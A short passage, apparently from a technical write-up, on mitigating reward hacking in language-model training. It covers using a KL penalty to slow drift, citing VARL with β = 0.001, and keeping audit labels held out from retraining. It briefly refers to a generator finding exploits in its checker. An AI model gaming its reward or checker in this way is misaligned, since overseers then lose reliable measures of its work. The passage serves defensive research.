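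Developers can combine these methods with a KL penalty. VARL's objective includes one, with β = 0.001 in the story-writing experiments. For methods that depend on fresh labels, a stronger penalty helps because slower drift gives people more time to find an exploit before it dominates the outputs. Developers who combine audits with retraining can also use each label both to correct the current update and to improve the checker. They should keep some labels out of both uses so that the final audit doesn't test the generator on examples that shaped it.
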